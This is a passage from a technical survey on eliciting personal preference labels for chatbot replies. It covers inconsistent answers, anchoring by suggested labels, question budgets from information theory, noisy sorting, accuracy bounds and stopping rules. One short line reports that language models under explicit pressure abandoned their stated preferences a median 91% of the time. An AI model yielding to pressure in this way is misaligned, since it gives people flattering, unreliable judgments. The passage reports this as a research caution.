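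Robertson and colleagues repeat each question until one answer has a convincing majority. Taking the best of three answers lowers the error rate from 10% to 2.8%, but takes an average of 2.2 questions per label. A budget of 20 questions would then cover only about nine labels, so it's better to repeat only the questions whose answers conflict.

The calculation assumes that the person considers the question afresh each time. Asking them to confirm an answer immediately does little to make them reconsider it. In their larger study, Boerstler and colleagues asked participants to confirm each choice before it counted, and people went back less than 2% of the time, even on the divisive pairs. It's better to wait, ask other questions in between, and swap the positions of the replies.

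Linking questions test a disputed pair, A and B, by asking the person to compare each with another reply, D. If they prefer A to D and D to B, this supports A over B. If D is better than both or worse than both, the answers provide little evidence about the disputed pair. This happens two times in three when D's position is random, so a reply that the model ranks between A and B is a better choice. The person can't rely on a remembered answer, and the new questions also label two more pairs.

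Lowering the weight of the answers takes no more questions, because the conflict is resolved using the model. In the earlier example, where A, B and C had strengths 8, 4 and 2, the order A, B, C has a 73% chance of being right when the answers form a cycle and the error rate is 10%. That is almost as good as repeating all three questions, but only if the model's probabilities fit this person.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, estimate how much weight each person's answers deserve when nobody can repeat the questions. They show users one reply from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, and assume that

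P(user picks the stronger model's reply) = 1/2 + η(p − 1/2),

where p is the probability that a careful user would pick it and η is the user's attentiveness. Someone with η = 0 is flipping a coin. The method needs plenty of answers. If careful users pick the stronger model 60% of the time, it takes about 150 answers to distinguish one of them from a coin-flipper with reasonable confidence. Someone who simply likes the weaker model's style would also look careless. The method therefore suits a large platform better than one person answering 20 questions.

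Letting people answer "no preference" prevents some contradictions. Of the 821 judgments that *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept after quality checks, 18% were "about the same". The search can leave such a pair out of the evidence and give it whichever label fits best. It shouldn't treat the two replies as exactly equal, because small differences add up. Someone may see no difference between A and B, or between B and C, and still prefer A to C. The option also lets people avoid difficult trade-offs, where their answers would reveal the most about what they value. Asking "which would you choose if you had to?" afterwards recovers some of that information but takes one more question.

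None of these remedies is right if the preference depends on a relevant context. For example, someone who wants blunt replies at work and gentle ones at home hasn't contradicted themselves. The case description needs to include the setting, and each setting needs its own label.

### Showing people the conflict

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether people regard their own rule-breaking as an error. The experiment had 110 participants, mostly students, and three stages:

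1. Participants saw abstract rules and said whether they wanted each rule to make choices for them. One rule was transitivity. Another, called consistency, was always to make the same choice between the same two options.
2. They chose between lotteries with real prizes. Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked lotteries on which people often break the rules.
3. When someone's choices broke a rule they had endorsed, a screen showed the rule and the choices together. The person could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone.

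In the study, 83% of participants endorsed transitivity, and 43% of those who endorsed it then broke it at least once. For consistency, 85% endorsed the rule and 46% of those then broke it at least once. Across all six rules, people who endorsed a rule broke it about as often as people who didn't.

Nielsen and Rehbeck also included reversed rules, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, you choose C over A", to check whether people would follow any rule they were shown. The table shows what people did when their choices violated rules they had endorsed.

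| Rule | Violations | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% | 8% |
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Reversed transitivity | 22 | 0% | 50% | 23% | 27% |
| All reversed rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one rule at a time. They found that people changed their choices to fit the real rule significantly more often than to fit its reverse for only two rules, transitivity and the rule that an option chosen from a set of three should also win a direct comparison with either of the others. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the second rule, with smaller effects. The reanalysis settles little about consistency, because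 the data contain only seven violations of the reversed rule.

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) used a similar procedure with hypothetical retirement investments. After they showed 596 students their conflicting choices, the students' reconsidered choices were, on average, more consistent with almost all of the rules.

These results make it reasonable to show people a cycle and let them fix it. People can correct up to three answers on one screen, so this may be more efficient than repeating the questions. But all three studies used choices about money. Chatbot replies take longer to read and differ in less obvious ways, so people may find a cycle among them harder to resolve.

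The screen should show the replies in full, not just which the person chose. Wu had 50 people compare chatbot replies and then explain some of their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the rejected reply as the one they had chosen. The participants missed 91% of these swaps, and some praised the reply they had just rejected. A person's explanation of an earlier answer is therefore weak evidence that they meant that answer.

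### Should the person revise?

A cycle in someone's answers isn't in itself a good reason to change any particular one of them. The method of reflective equilibrium can provide a better reason, because considering principles and arguments can reveal irregularities and distortions in the person's judgments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Rawls, who named the method, proposed it partly because people's everyday moral judgments contain such flaws.

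Suppose someone prefers reply A to B, B to C, and C to A because they chose the more accurate reply twice and the kinder one once. When they see this cycle, they might decide that accuracy matters more, or that kindness should take priority when the user is upset. Either decision also helps to label other cases, more than answering one of the same questions again would.

Rawls also allowed people to set aside judgments they had made with hesitation, which resembles giving less weight to a "slightly better" answer. Critics object that further reflection might have supported a hesitant judgment, so lowering its weight seems safer than discarding it.

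One objection to revision is that the same person may be able to settle on several different sets of answers, a possibility Rawls accepted. When three answers form a cycle, reversing any one of them produces a valid ranking, and the person might be able to defend all three rankings. The revised labels then record one position the person could hold, without showing that there were others.

The person's final answers may also depend on the order in which they consider things. The encyclopedia describes a study in which the order and framing of cases influenced professional philosophers' judgments, and neither reflection nor expertise in the topic reduced the effect. When a screen lists three conflicting answers, people may be more likely to change the last one. Randomising the order prevents this from biasing the labels in one direction, but individual answers remain partly arbitrary.

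A machine's explanation of the conflict can also add less than it seems to. The philosopher Norman Daniels argued that the theories supporting a principle should rest on different judgments from those the principle already fits. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If a system infers from the first two answers that the person values accuracy, then gives this as a reason to reverse the third, it has only restated the first two. The person needs some other reason to think that the choice between A and C should depend on accuracy.

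Finally, people may revise their answers because they think someone expects them to. Nielsen and Rehbeck worded their screen neutrally, but people still changed their choices to fit the reversed rules in 20% of violations. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) argues that existing tests of whether violations are mistakes all involve some "education" or "preaching". It should therefore be as easy for the person to keep contradictory answers as to change them.

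### Anchoring by suggested labels

People may feel more pressure to agree when the machine proposes an answer. Showing them the labels from a search and asking them only to correct mistakes risks *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, though it looks faster than asking them to judge each case from scratch.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. The annotators marked which themes, such as vaccine hesitancy, appeared in excerpts from community conversations. Some worked without help, while others saw suggestions from a language model, either as a list below the text or as highlighted options.

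The suggestions shifted the annotators' labels significantly toward the model's and didn't save time. Annotators took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4 on the main data set, though part of the difference may come from an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful. Annotators with suggestions generally felt more confident. They failed simple checks of understanding no more often than the others, so the shift doesn't seem to come from clicking through without reading.

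When Schroeder and colleagues used the assisted labels as gold labels, the language model's measured accuracy rose significantly. The same thing could happen in preference elicitation. If people see the search's labels before answering, they will tend to confirm those labels even when the labels are wrong. The effect could be larger for preferences, because people can't check a suggested preference against what a speaker said, as they can when labeling themes in a text.

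It's therefore better for the person to answer before seeing any machine label. If the answer conflicts with their other answers, the screen can show the conflict without showing how the search would resolve it. When suggestions are unavoidable, rejecting one should take no more work than accepting it. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) hypothesises that people correct fewer suggested labels when each correction takes more effort.

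Researchers can't safely use language models as simulated respondents to test for this kind of pressure. When Wu also put explicit pressure on 13 models that had just stated a preference between two replies, the median rate of giving in was 91%.

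## How many questions are needed

A yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit of information, so no question is guaranteed to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities. Four replies can be ranked in 24 ways, but four answers can distinguish only 2⁴ = 16 rankings, so the worst case takes at least five questions. If all 24 rankings are equally likely, no strategy can average fewer than log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 questions. The best strategy using pairwise comparisons averages 4.67 and never takes more than five.

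Twenty correct answers can distinguish about a million (2²⁰) labelings, which is enough to rank nine replies but not ten. There are 2²⁰⁰⁰ ways to label 2,000 cases, so to get 2,000 correct labels from 20 answers, nearly all the information in those labels has to come from the model and the logical rules.

### What a good model saves

When some labelings are more likely than others, the minimum depends on the entropy of the whole labeling,

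H = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y),

where the sum covers every possible labeling y. The average number of questions is at least H, and the best strategy stays below H + 1 if the person can answer any yes-or-no question about the labeling. The best strategy comes from a method for compressing data that David Huffman published in 1952:

1. List every possible labeling with its probability.
2. Join the two least likely into a group, and give the group the sum of their probabilities.
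3. Treat the group as a single item, and repeat until one group contains everything.
4. Undo the joins in reverse order, each time asking which of the two parts contains the person's labeling.

Unlikely labelings join early, so it takes more questions to reach them.

Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2017), in *Twenty (simple) questions*, explain where the two limits come from. Suppose a strategy reaches labeling y after ℓ(y) questions. Someone who answered by flipping a coin would reach y with probability 2^(−ℓ(y)), and these probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The average number of questions is

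Σ P(y)ℓ(y) = H + Σ P(y) log₂(P(y) / 2^(−ℓ(y))).

The last sum measures the mismatch between the real probabilities and the coin-flip ones. It is never negative, which gives the lower limit. The upper limit comes from giving each labeling log₂(1/P(y)) questions, rounded up. The rounding adds less than one question, and Huffman's method does at least as well.

In the earlier run with four replies, six orders remained after the person said A over B and C over D, with probabilities from 11% to 24% and an entropy of 2.54 bits. Huffman's method needs 2.56 further questions on average to find the person's order. But its first question is whether the order is one of A, B, C, D; A, C, D, B; or C, A, B, D, which most people would find tedious to answer. Ordinary comparisons need 2.60 further questions on average, only 0.04 more.

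Dagan and colleagues proved that simple questions can also come close to the minimum when the possibilities have a natural order. Suppose someone has ranked ten replies and must place an eleventh in one of 11 positions. If a model's uncertainty about the position is H bits, comparing the new reply with ranked ones takes at most H + 2 questions on average. Also allowing questions of the form "does it belong exactly here?" lowers the limit to H + 1, although in a ranking such a question usually combines two comparisons. With one bit of uncertainty, three comparisons are enough on average, while repeated halving without a model takes about 3.5.

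The same approach guarantees little when the labels are asked about one at a time. With 2,000 labels, the limit becomes H + 2,000 questions, which is no better than asking about every case.

### Asking about several labels at once

Suppose a model is 95% sure of each of 2,000 independent labels. Their total entropy is about 573 bits, so settling every label takes at least 573 yes/no questions on average. A person who judges one case at a time has to judge all 2,000. Getting closer to 573 requires questions about several labels at once.

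Marchesoni-Acland, Kherroubi and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal and Efficient Binary Questioning for Human-in-the-Loop Annotation*, developed a practical alternative to Huffman's method, which has to list all 2ᴺ labelings of N cases. They describe that list as unmanageable even for 20 cases. Their program shows the person a few cases with the model's labels and asks whether all of them are right. After a "no", it drops the least certain case and asks about the rest. If the remaining labels are all right, the dropped label must have been wrong, so the program can correct it without another question. The program chooses the size of each group by simulating a few steps ahead.

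In the example with 2,000 labels, groups of six would need about 720 questions. Marchesoni-Acland and colleagues tested their program on artificial problems with ten labels each, averaging over 1,000 random data sets:

| Problem | Entropy according to the model | Huffman's method | Practical method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two overlapping clusters | 2.77 | 2.80 | 3.46 |
| Labels drawn from a known formula | 6.03 | 6.11 | 6.31 |
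| Model with inaccurate probabilities | 7.33 | 5.08 | 5.20 |

The practical method needed 24% more questions than Huffman's on the first problem and 2% to 3% more on the others.

The number of questions saved on real images depended on the model's accuracy. With a model that was 93% accurate at classifying photographs of house numbers, the program obtained 2,500 labels from 348 questions. Labeling all 6,000 images took about 2,190 questions, because the program left the hardest images until last. With a model that was 67% accurate on photographs of objects, the first 2,500 labels took 1,932 questions at the best setting, and one setting saved no questions.

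These figures count questions and ignore reading time. Marchesoni-Acland and colleagues acknowledge that judging three cases together probably takes longer than judging one. Group questions suit cases that people can check at a glance. With chatbot replies, the person would still have to read every reply in the group, so most of the saving would disappear. Showing the model's labels first also risks the anchoring described in the previous section.

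The third problem in the table shows that the entropy is a lower limit only if the model's probabilities are right. There the model was too cautious, so its entropy overstated the number of questions needed. Overconfidence is worse. Suppose a model is 99% sure of every label but right about only 80% of them. Going by its entropy, we would expect to need 0.08 questions per label, but a strategy built on its probabilities would take about 1.34, compared with one if we asked about each case separately.

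### What transitivity saves

Transitivity makes many comparisons unnecessary, and the saving grows with the number of replies. The last column of the table is log₂ n!, rounded up.

| Replies | Pairs | Fewest answers that can settle any ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 10 | 45 | 22 |
| 64 | 2,016 | 296 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 525 |

A set of n replies has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, but the minimum number of answers needed to rank them grows roughly as n log₂ n. Good sorting algorithms come close to this minimum. Quicksort, which the pivot method resembles, takes 648 comparisons on average for 100 replies. Fully ranking 64 replies still takes far more than a budget of 20 questions allows. If the 2,000 cases all have different prompts, transitivity doesn't connect them, so sorting doesn't reduce the number of questions.

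People's answers aren't always consistent with one ranking, but sorting tolerates some errors. In *Just Sort It!*, Maystre and Grossglauser (2015) proved favorable guarantees for Quicksort when answers follow the Bradley-Terry model. They also tested sorting the items repeatedly, which matched the best existing methods with a tiny fraction of the computation and did much better than asking random questions. This result is encouraging for a group of annotators, but one person would soon run out of patience with repeated sorting.

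### What known features save

A ranking needs far fewer answers if it depends on only a few known features. Suppose 100 replies differ only in length, and the person prefers whichever reply is closer to some ideal length. Their choice between two replies shows whether the ideal is above or below the midpoint of the two lengths. The 4,950 pairs have at most 4,950 different midpoints, which divide the range of lengths into at most 4,951 intervals, each corresponding to one ranking. Asking about the pair whose midpoint is in the middle of the remaining intervals rules out about half of them, so repeating this step settles all 4,950 labels in at most 13 answers.

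Kevin Jamieson and Robert Nowak generalised this idea in 2011 to items in d-dimensional space. Their method goes through the pairs in random order and skips any whose answer follows from earlier answers. According to *Active Learning Using Smooth Relative Regret Approximations with Applications* (2011), the average number of questions is of the order of d log n without errors and d log² n under one model of errors.

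Few rankings are possible in a space with few dimensions. With 100 replies and two features, each of the 4,950 pairs of replies divides the plane along a line, and these lines create at most 12.3 million regions, each corresponding to one ranking. Identifying one of these rankings takes at most 24 bits, compared with 525 bits for an arbitrary ranking of 100 replies.

The savings depend on knowing a small set of features that covers what the person cares about. A language model's internal representation of a reply has thousands of dimensions, which makes d log n larger than the number of questions ordinary sorting takes. If the features leave out something the person cares about, such as humor, the method will deduce wrong labels from correct answers. Zhao and Jun's guarantee has the same weakness.

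### Rankings from answers that contain cycles

In *An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences*, Ailon (2010) showed that an algorithm can find a ranking close to a person's preferences without asking about every pair, even if the answers contain cycles. The algorithm uses earlier answers to choose its questions, and makes no assumption about why people contradict themselves. If the person judged every pair, the algorithm's ranking would contradict at most 1 + ε times as many of those judgments as the ranking that contradicts the fewest.

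The number of questions is on the order of n(log n)⁵/ε⁶. This grows only slightly faster than n, so for very large sets it is a small fraction of the number of pairs. But even ignoring ε and any constants, n(log n)⁵ falls below the number of pairs only once a set has about a million replies. For the sets in this field, the theorem is evidence that choosing questions adaptively can help in principle, but it doesn't give a practical number of questions to ask.

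### The cost of occasional mistakes

Sorting ten replies can take 22 comparisons. If each comparison has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 22 are right is 10%.

Repeating every comparison solves this problem but requires many more answers. If the person answers each question until they have given the same reply four times, each comparison takes 4.4 answers on average, or about 98 in total. This raises the chance of a correct ranking to 94%.

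Information theory sets a lower limit on the number of questions. An answer with error rate q provides at most 1 − H(q) bits, where H(q) is the entropy of a yes-or-no label. That is 0.53 bits at an error rate of 10% and 0.28 bits at 20%. Ranking ten replies reliably from scratch takes at least about 41 answers at a 10% error rate, compared with 22 if the person never errs. A strategy that repeats only doubtful comparisons should need between 41 and 98 answers.

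By the same calculation, 20 answers provide at most 10.6 bits of information at an error rate of 10% and 5.6 bits at 20%. Without help from a model, that is only enough to rank about six replies at the 10% error rate and about four at 20%.

### Mistakes that repeat

Repeating a question doesn't help if the person makes the same mistake again.

*Noisy Sorting Without Resampling* (Braverman and Mossel, 2007) models a person who gives the same answer each time they are asked about a pair. Each answer is right with probability at least 1/2 + γ, and errors on different pairs are independent. The person may therefore always put A and B in the wrong order, but other comparisons still provide independent evidence about where A and B belong in the ranking.

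The best estimate is the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers. If every answer is wrong with the same probability p, a ranking that contradicts k of m answers would produce those answers with probability

pᵏ(1 − p)^(m−k).

When the probability p that an answer is wrong is below 1/2, each additional answer that contradicts a ranking makes the full set of answers less likely under that ranking. If all rankings were equally likely beforehand, the one with the fewest contradictions is therefore the most probable.

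This ranking usually isn't exactly right when there are many replies. If A and B are neighbors in the true order, every other reply is either better than both or worse than both. Comparisons with other replies, including linking questions, therefore give no evidence about which of the two is better, and only the direct answer does. With 100 replies there are 99 pairs of neighbors, so at an error rate of 10%, about ten pairs would have a wrong direct answer that no other question could correct.

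Pairs that are far apart in the ranking are easier to order reliably, because many replies lie between them and each provides evidence. Braverman and Mossel proved that the best-fitting ranking is close to the true one, and that their algorithm can find it with on the order of n log n questions. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020) uses this result and relies only on comparisons between items that are well separated in the estimated order. One could likewise treat preference labels for distant pairs as settled and those for neighbors as uncertain.

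The algorithm is impractical because its running time is n raised to a power of the order of 1/γ⁴, which is about 39 even at an error rate of 10% (γ = 0.4). In *Sorting from Noisy Information*, Braverman and Mossel (2009) later reduced the power to roughly 1/γ³. They also analysed complete rankings that contain errors, and found that the problem gets easier as the number of rankings increases. For a few dozen replies, the integer program for finding the closest ranking is a better choice.

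All of this assumes that errors on different pairs are independent. If someone's errors all point the same way, more questions of the same kind will only make a wrong ranking look more certain.

### What coherence can guarantee

Qiu and colleagues offer a guarantee that covers any set of cases, with or without rankings. It uses their coherence theorem, described earlier, under which a labeling's accuracy on all the cases differs from its accuracy on the N answered ones by at most r, with probability at least 1 − δ. To penalize low coherence, they subtract r from the share of answers each labeling matches, then choose the labeling with the highest score.

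A labeling's score is the share of the person's answers it matches minus its penalty r, and the theorem guarantees that the chosen labeling's accuracy is at least its score. If the person's answers are all correct, the true labeling matches 100% of them and scores 1 − r*, where r* is its penalty. The chosen labeling has the highest score, so its score, and therefore its accuracy, is at least 1 − r*.

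Qiu and colleagues state a weaker version,

accuracy ≥ 1 − √((2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N), with G = −2χ* + log₂ e,

where χ* is the coherence of the true labeling. Their proof goes through an intermediate result that subtracts the penalty twice, so it allows twice the error and requires four times as many answers.

A third bound is available if the search treats the answers as hard constraints. A labeling with accuracy below 1 − ε matches N randomly chosen answers with probability less than (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−εN). Few inaccurate labelings therefore survive many answers. Giving each labeling a share of the allowed failure probability δ in proportion to its probability under the model leads to

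accuracy ≥ 1 − (ln(1/P*) + ln(1/δ)) / N

for the most coherent labeling that fits all the answers, where P* = 2^χ* is the model's probability for the true labeling. Learning theorists call this kind of result an Occam bound.

The table shows how many answers each version requires when δ = 0.05 and the true labeling has a coherence of −20, meaning the model gives that labeling a probability of about one in a million.

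| Guaranteed accuracy | Qiu and colleagues' statement | Direct derivation | Hard constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0% | 92 | 23 | 17 |
| 50% | 367 | 92 | 34 |
| 80% | 2,289 | 573 | 85 |
| 90% | 9,153 | 2,289 | 169 |

Coin flips would get about half of the labels right, so a guarantee below 50% is useless. With 2,000 cases, the first two versions need more than 2,000 answers to guarantee 90% accuracy. The third is much better, but it still guarantees only 16% accuracy with 20 answers.

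A coherence of −20 is also optimistic for 2,000 cases. In the earlier example, where the model gave each label in a sensible mixture a probability of 0.90, coherence was about −305. At that coherence, even the third bound would require about 2,140 answers for 90% accuracy. Nobody knows the coherence of the true labeling in advance, and it tends to be lowest for people with unusual preferences, who therefore need the most questions.

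The methods may need fewer answers in practice than these large numbers, because the bounds cover the worst case. Qiu and colleagues also caution that maximising a lower limit on accuracy doesn't necessarily give the best method. If a million labelings were equally likely and every question split the remaining ones in half, 20 answers would identify the right one with certainty.

The bounds all require cases drawn independently and at random, so they don't cover deliberately chosen questions. For example, if the person is asked only about technical prompts because the model's predictions for them are uncertain, a labeling could match every answer and still be wrong about every personal prompt. A random sample with enough questions would probably reveal the error.

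Qiu and colleagues also conjecture that the best number of unlabeled cases grows in proportion to the number of labeled ones. With too many unlabeled cases, the model's bias toward coherent labels can outweigh the person's answers. Their argument is heuristic, and the labeled cases include relevant examples from the model's original training, which are hard to count. Still, the conjecture is a reason to test the search on a few hundred cases before using 20 answers to label thousands.

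### Quick answers and careful ones

The person could give a few careful answers or many quick ones. If careful answers are wrong 5% of the time and quick ones 20%, a careful answer provides at most 0.71 bits and a quick one at most 0.28. Quick answers therefore provide more information per minute if a careful answer takes more than 2.6 times as long.

This comparison works only if the errors are random. Quick answers tend to favor fluent replies, for example, and a thousand of them would still have that bias. If the labels are meant to reflect the person's considered judgment, some careful answers are essential.

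Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, prove a related result. They start with free but possibly biased predictions from two AI models. One can pay 1 unit to learn which prediction is closer to the truth, or ρ units to learn the truth itself. With a total budget of B, the constraint is

ρ × (number of careful labels) + (number of cheap comparisons) ≤ B.

The optimal plan includes comparisons if ρ, the cost of a careful label divided by the cost of a comparison, exceeds the corresponding ratio of information gained. For example, if a careful label provides four times as much information as a comparison, comparisons are worth including when a careful label costs more than four times as much. But if careful labels contain information that comparisons don't, the uncertainty of the estimate grows without limit as the share of careful labels approaches zero.

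One study tested a planned mixture of careful ratings and comparisons on 5,512 online requests that people had rated for politeness, using predictions from GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model, to estimate how politeness relates to hedging words such as "maybe". When a careful rating cost 100 times as much as a comparison, the mixture gave substantially narrower confidence intervals than spending the whole budget on careful ratings. The intervals still contained the correct value about as often as they should.

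The method doesn't transfer directly to a budget of 20 questions. It estimates a single overall relationship and doesn't label individual cases. In the politeness test, it also used 1,000 fully rated requests just to plan how to allocate the budget. The comparisons came from the stored ratings, so the test didn't measure how well people make comparisons.

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied labels more directly. They trained Llama 3 8B to answer yes-or-no versions of questions about science and common sense, first on cheap labels and then on careful ones. A careful label cost a notional $1 and a cheap one $0.10. These are the results averaged over three data sets:

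| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap in the best mixture |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

At $257, the best split was about half the money on each kind of label. Using uncertainty sampling to choose which examples got careful labels raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at this budget, but made no difference at the others. Adding two examples to the prompt helped more at $65, raising accuracy from 70% to 75%.

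The cheap labels in these results came from a small language model that Mallen and Belrose had trained on 8,000 correct labels. Someone who wants to learn one person's tastes doesn't have such a model, so the apparent advantage of cheap labels on a small budget may not apply. Larger models also needed fewer careful labels. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy on a test of general knowledge after training on ten of them.

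The closest equivalent in preference elicitation is to treat the search's labels as the low-effort ones and use the person's time for careful answers. Twenty careful answers may be enough to direct a strong model toward a preference it can already represent, but they can't teach it thousands of unrelated exceptions.

### Estimating a budget

Combining the limits above gives a rough estimate. Suppose a model's uncertainty about a person's labeling is 20 bits and the person makes mistakes on 10% of answers.

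1. **Decide what has to be right.** If 20 labels are independent toss-ups, getting all of them right takes 20 correct answers. Getting 90% right on average takes only 16, because guesses will be right for half of the other four.
2. **Estimate the uncertainty in bits.** For a full ranking with no model, use log₂ n!. With a model, draw labelings with the Gibbs sampler at β = 1 and average −χ over them. This gives the entropy H if the model's probabilities are accurate.
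3. **Allow for mistakes.** Divide by the information per answer, 1 − H(q). At a 10% error rate, 20 bits require at least 38 answers. At 20%, which some of the studies of repeated answers suggest, they require at least 72.
4. **Allow for imperfect questions.** Few questions split the possibilities exactly in half. Adding a quarter matches the largest excess over Huffman's method in Marchesoni-Acland and colleagues' artificial problems, and raises 38 answers to about 48. Questions about single labels may need a larger allowance.
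5. **Add random check questions.** Five checks bring the total to 53.
6. **Convert questions into time.** At the median of 1.92 minutes per comparison in *JudgmentBench*, 53 questions take about 100 minutes. That is probably several sessions.
7. **Work backward if this is too long.** With 20 questions, five of them checks, the other 15 provide at most 8 bits. After the allowance for imperfect questions, that is about 6.4 bits, enough to choose among roughly 80 labelings. The options are to include fewer replies, to ask about a few general qualities instead of every case, or to accept more errors.
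8. **Simulate the whole procedure.** Draw several labelings from the model and treat each as a person's true preferences. Answer the program's questions from that labeling, make 10% of the answers wrong, and record the accuracy of the final labels after 5, 10, 20 and 40 questions.

The simulation is the most useful step because it includes the real selection rule and search. But the simulated people come from the same model that guides the search, so the simulation will underestimate how many questions are needed for anyone whose labels the model predicts poorly. Repeating it with labelings from a different model, or with answers from a few real people, gives a better estimate of how many questions to add.

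## When to stop, and how to detect a consistent but wrong labeling

A session should end when more questions would add too little to be worth asking. Most signs that it has reached this point come from the same model that produced the labels, so they can all look good even when the labeling is wrong. Checking the labels against answers the search hasn't used is a more independent test.

### Stopping rules

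The simplest rule is to stop after a fixed number of questions. The person knows how long the session will take, but the stopping point doesn't depend on the labels. Someone whose labels were already correct after five questions may have to answer 20, and the session may end too soon for someone with unusual tastes.

*From Selection to Generation* (2025), a survey of methods for choosing which cases to label, lists the usual criteria for stopping: accuracy on a separate set of labeled cases levels off, the predictions stop changing, or the model's confidence is high enough.

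Pullar-Strecker, Dost and colleagues (2021), in *Hitting the Target*, compared 13 automatic rules on nine data sets, including one for spam detection. A classifier started with about ten correct labels and received ten more in each round. These are the results for five of the rules with one standard type of classifier:

| The rule stops when | Runs in which it stopped | Correlation between its signal and accuracy |
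|---|---|---|
| The last few classifiers give almost the same labels | 100% | 0.85 |
| No label changes between two rounds | 100% | 0.73 |
| Average uncertainty is very low | 83% | 0.69 |
| Even the least certain label has very low entropy | 11% | 0.47 |
| The classifier gets at least 90% of the newly requested labels right before training on them | 89% | 0.53 |

The two rules based on stable labels stopped close to the point where accuracy levelled off. The entropy rule stopped on only one of the nine data sets. But these classifiers learned only from correct labels, so there was little chance of their predictions settling on a wrong labeling. A consistency search, by contrast, can settle on a labeling before the person has answered any questions.

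**Stable labels.** Stability is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. If the search is exact and treats answers as hard constraints, the best labeling stays the best after any new answer that agrees with it. Labels that stay the same over three answers therefore show only that those answers agreed with them. Even if the questions were chosen at random, three agreements would rule out only accuracies below 37%, at the 95% confidence level.

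The top rule in the table measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For two labelings that are each 90% "yes", 95% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.72. Under the usual kappa threshold of 0.99, two balanced labelings of 2,000 cases can differ on at most ten labels. A search whose restarts typically differ on 100 labels would rarely pass, so the threshold has to allow for that variation.

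Stopping when **remaining entropy is low** is reliable only if the model's confidence is justified. *Efficient Biological Data Acquisition through Inference Set Design* (2024) stops acquiring labels once estimated accuracy passes a chosen threshold. Its guarantee assumes that predictions are calibrated, meaning that labels given 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. A model can be calibrated across a population and still be badly wrong about one person. For example, if it is 90% confident in every label, it could be right on 95% of labels for nine people in ten and on 45% for the tenth.

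In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) subtract a cost for each question from its expected information gain. Their robot stops asking when the result is negative for every possible question. They present a theorem that this is the right time to stop, but the rule accounts for only the next question, so it can end a session too early.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone has unusual tastes, in which case ten of their labels are independent toss-ups. Otherwise the model predicts all ten correctly. Asking whether their tastes are unusual provides 0.47 bits, and asking about one of the labels provides 0.29. If the rule requires each question to provide at least 0.5 bits, it stops immediately. But if the person said their tastes were unusual, asking about each of the ten labels would provide 1 bit. Asking about their tastes, and continuing only after a "yes", has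 an expected gain of 0.47 bits after subtracting 0.5 bits for every question asked.

It's also hard to say how many bits of information a question must offer to be worth asking. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) used simulated users to set this minimum so that questions would stop once performance had settled. The rule then did nearly as well as possible, but again with simulated users. In VISTA, Xu and colleagues avoid setting a minimum in bits by stopping when the best remaining question offers less than a fixed fraction of what the first one offered, though they still have to choose the fraction.

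Money or time is easier to judge. Pullar-Strecker and colleagues define the total cost as

(1 − a)mn + jl,

where a is accuracy, n is the number of predictions, m is the cost of a wrong one, j is the number of questions and l is the cost of each. Another question is then worthwhile if it should correct more than l/m labels. At $1.30 per answer and 10 cents per wrong label, that is 13 labels. In their example about mammograms, where a mistake cost $10,742 and a label $13.60, rules that stop late did well. When they considered advertising flyers, with costs of $20 and $1, the rules based on stable labels did best. The difficulty is predicting how many labels an answer will correct, and *Cost-minimising strategies for data labelling* (2007), which also weighs expected improvement against cost, acknowledges that such estimates can rest on a wrong model.

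**Agreement on held-out answers** is the only rule here that tests the labels against independent evidence, but it uses up questions. It also loses its value if one keeps checking until the result looks good. A labeling that is 80% accurate has a 33% chance of matching the person's answers to all five of five randomly chosen questions. If one checks three such labelings, each on five new questions, the chance that at least one matches all five answers is 70%. It's better to choose the stopping point by another rule and check once at the end.

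### Checking 20 held-out answers

Suppose the person answers 20 questions drawn at random from 2,000 cases, the search never sees the answers, and 18 of them agree with the labeling. The estimated accuracy is 90%. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval is the accuracy p at which 18 or more agreements would occur only 2.5% of the time:

190p¹⁸(1 − p)² + 20p¹⁹(1 − p) + p²⁰ = 0.025.

The solution is 68%, which is the lower end of the interval. The same calculation for 18 or fewer agreements gives an upper end of 99%. The labeling could therefore contain between about 25 and 630 wrong labels. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points either side of 90% would take about 140 answers.

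The result rules out guesswork, since coin flips would match 18 or more answers only once in about 5,000 tries. But if the person says "yes" to 90% of cases, labeling every case "yes" would also match 18 on average, so the check should include a comparison with that labeling.

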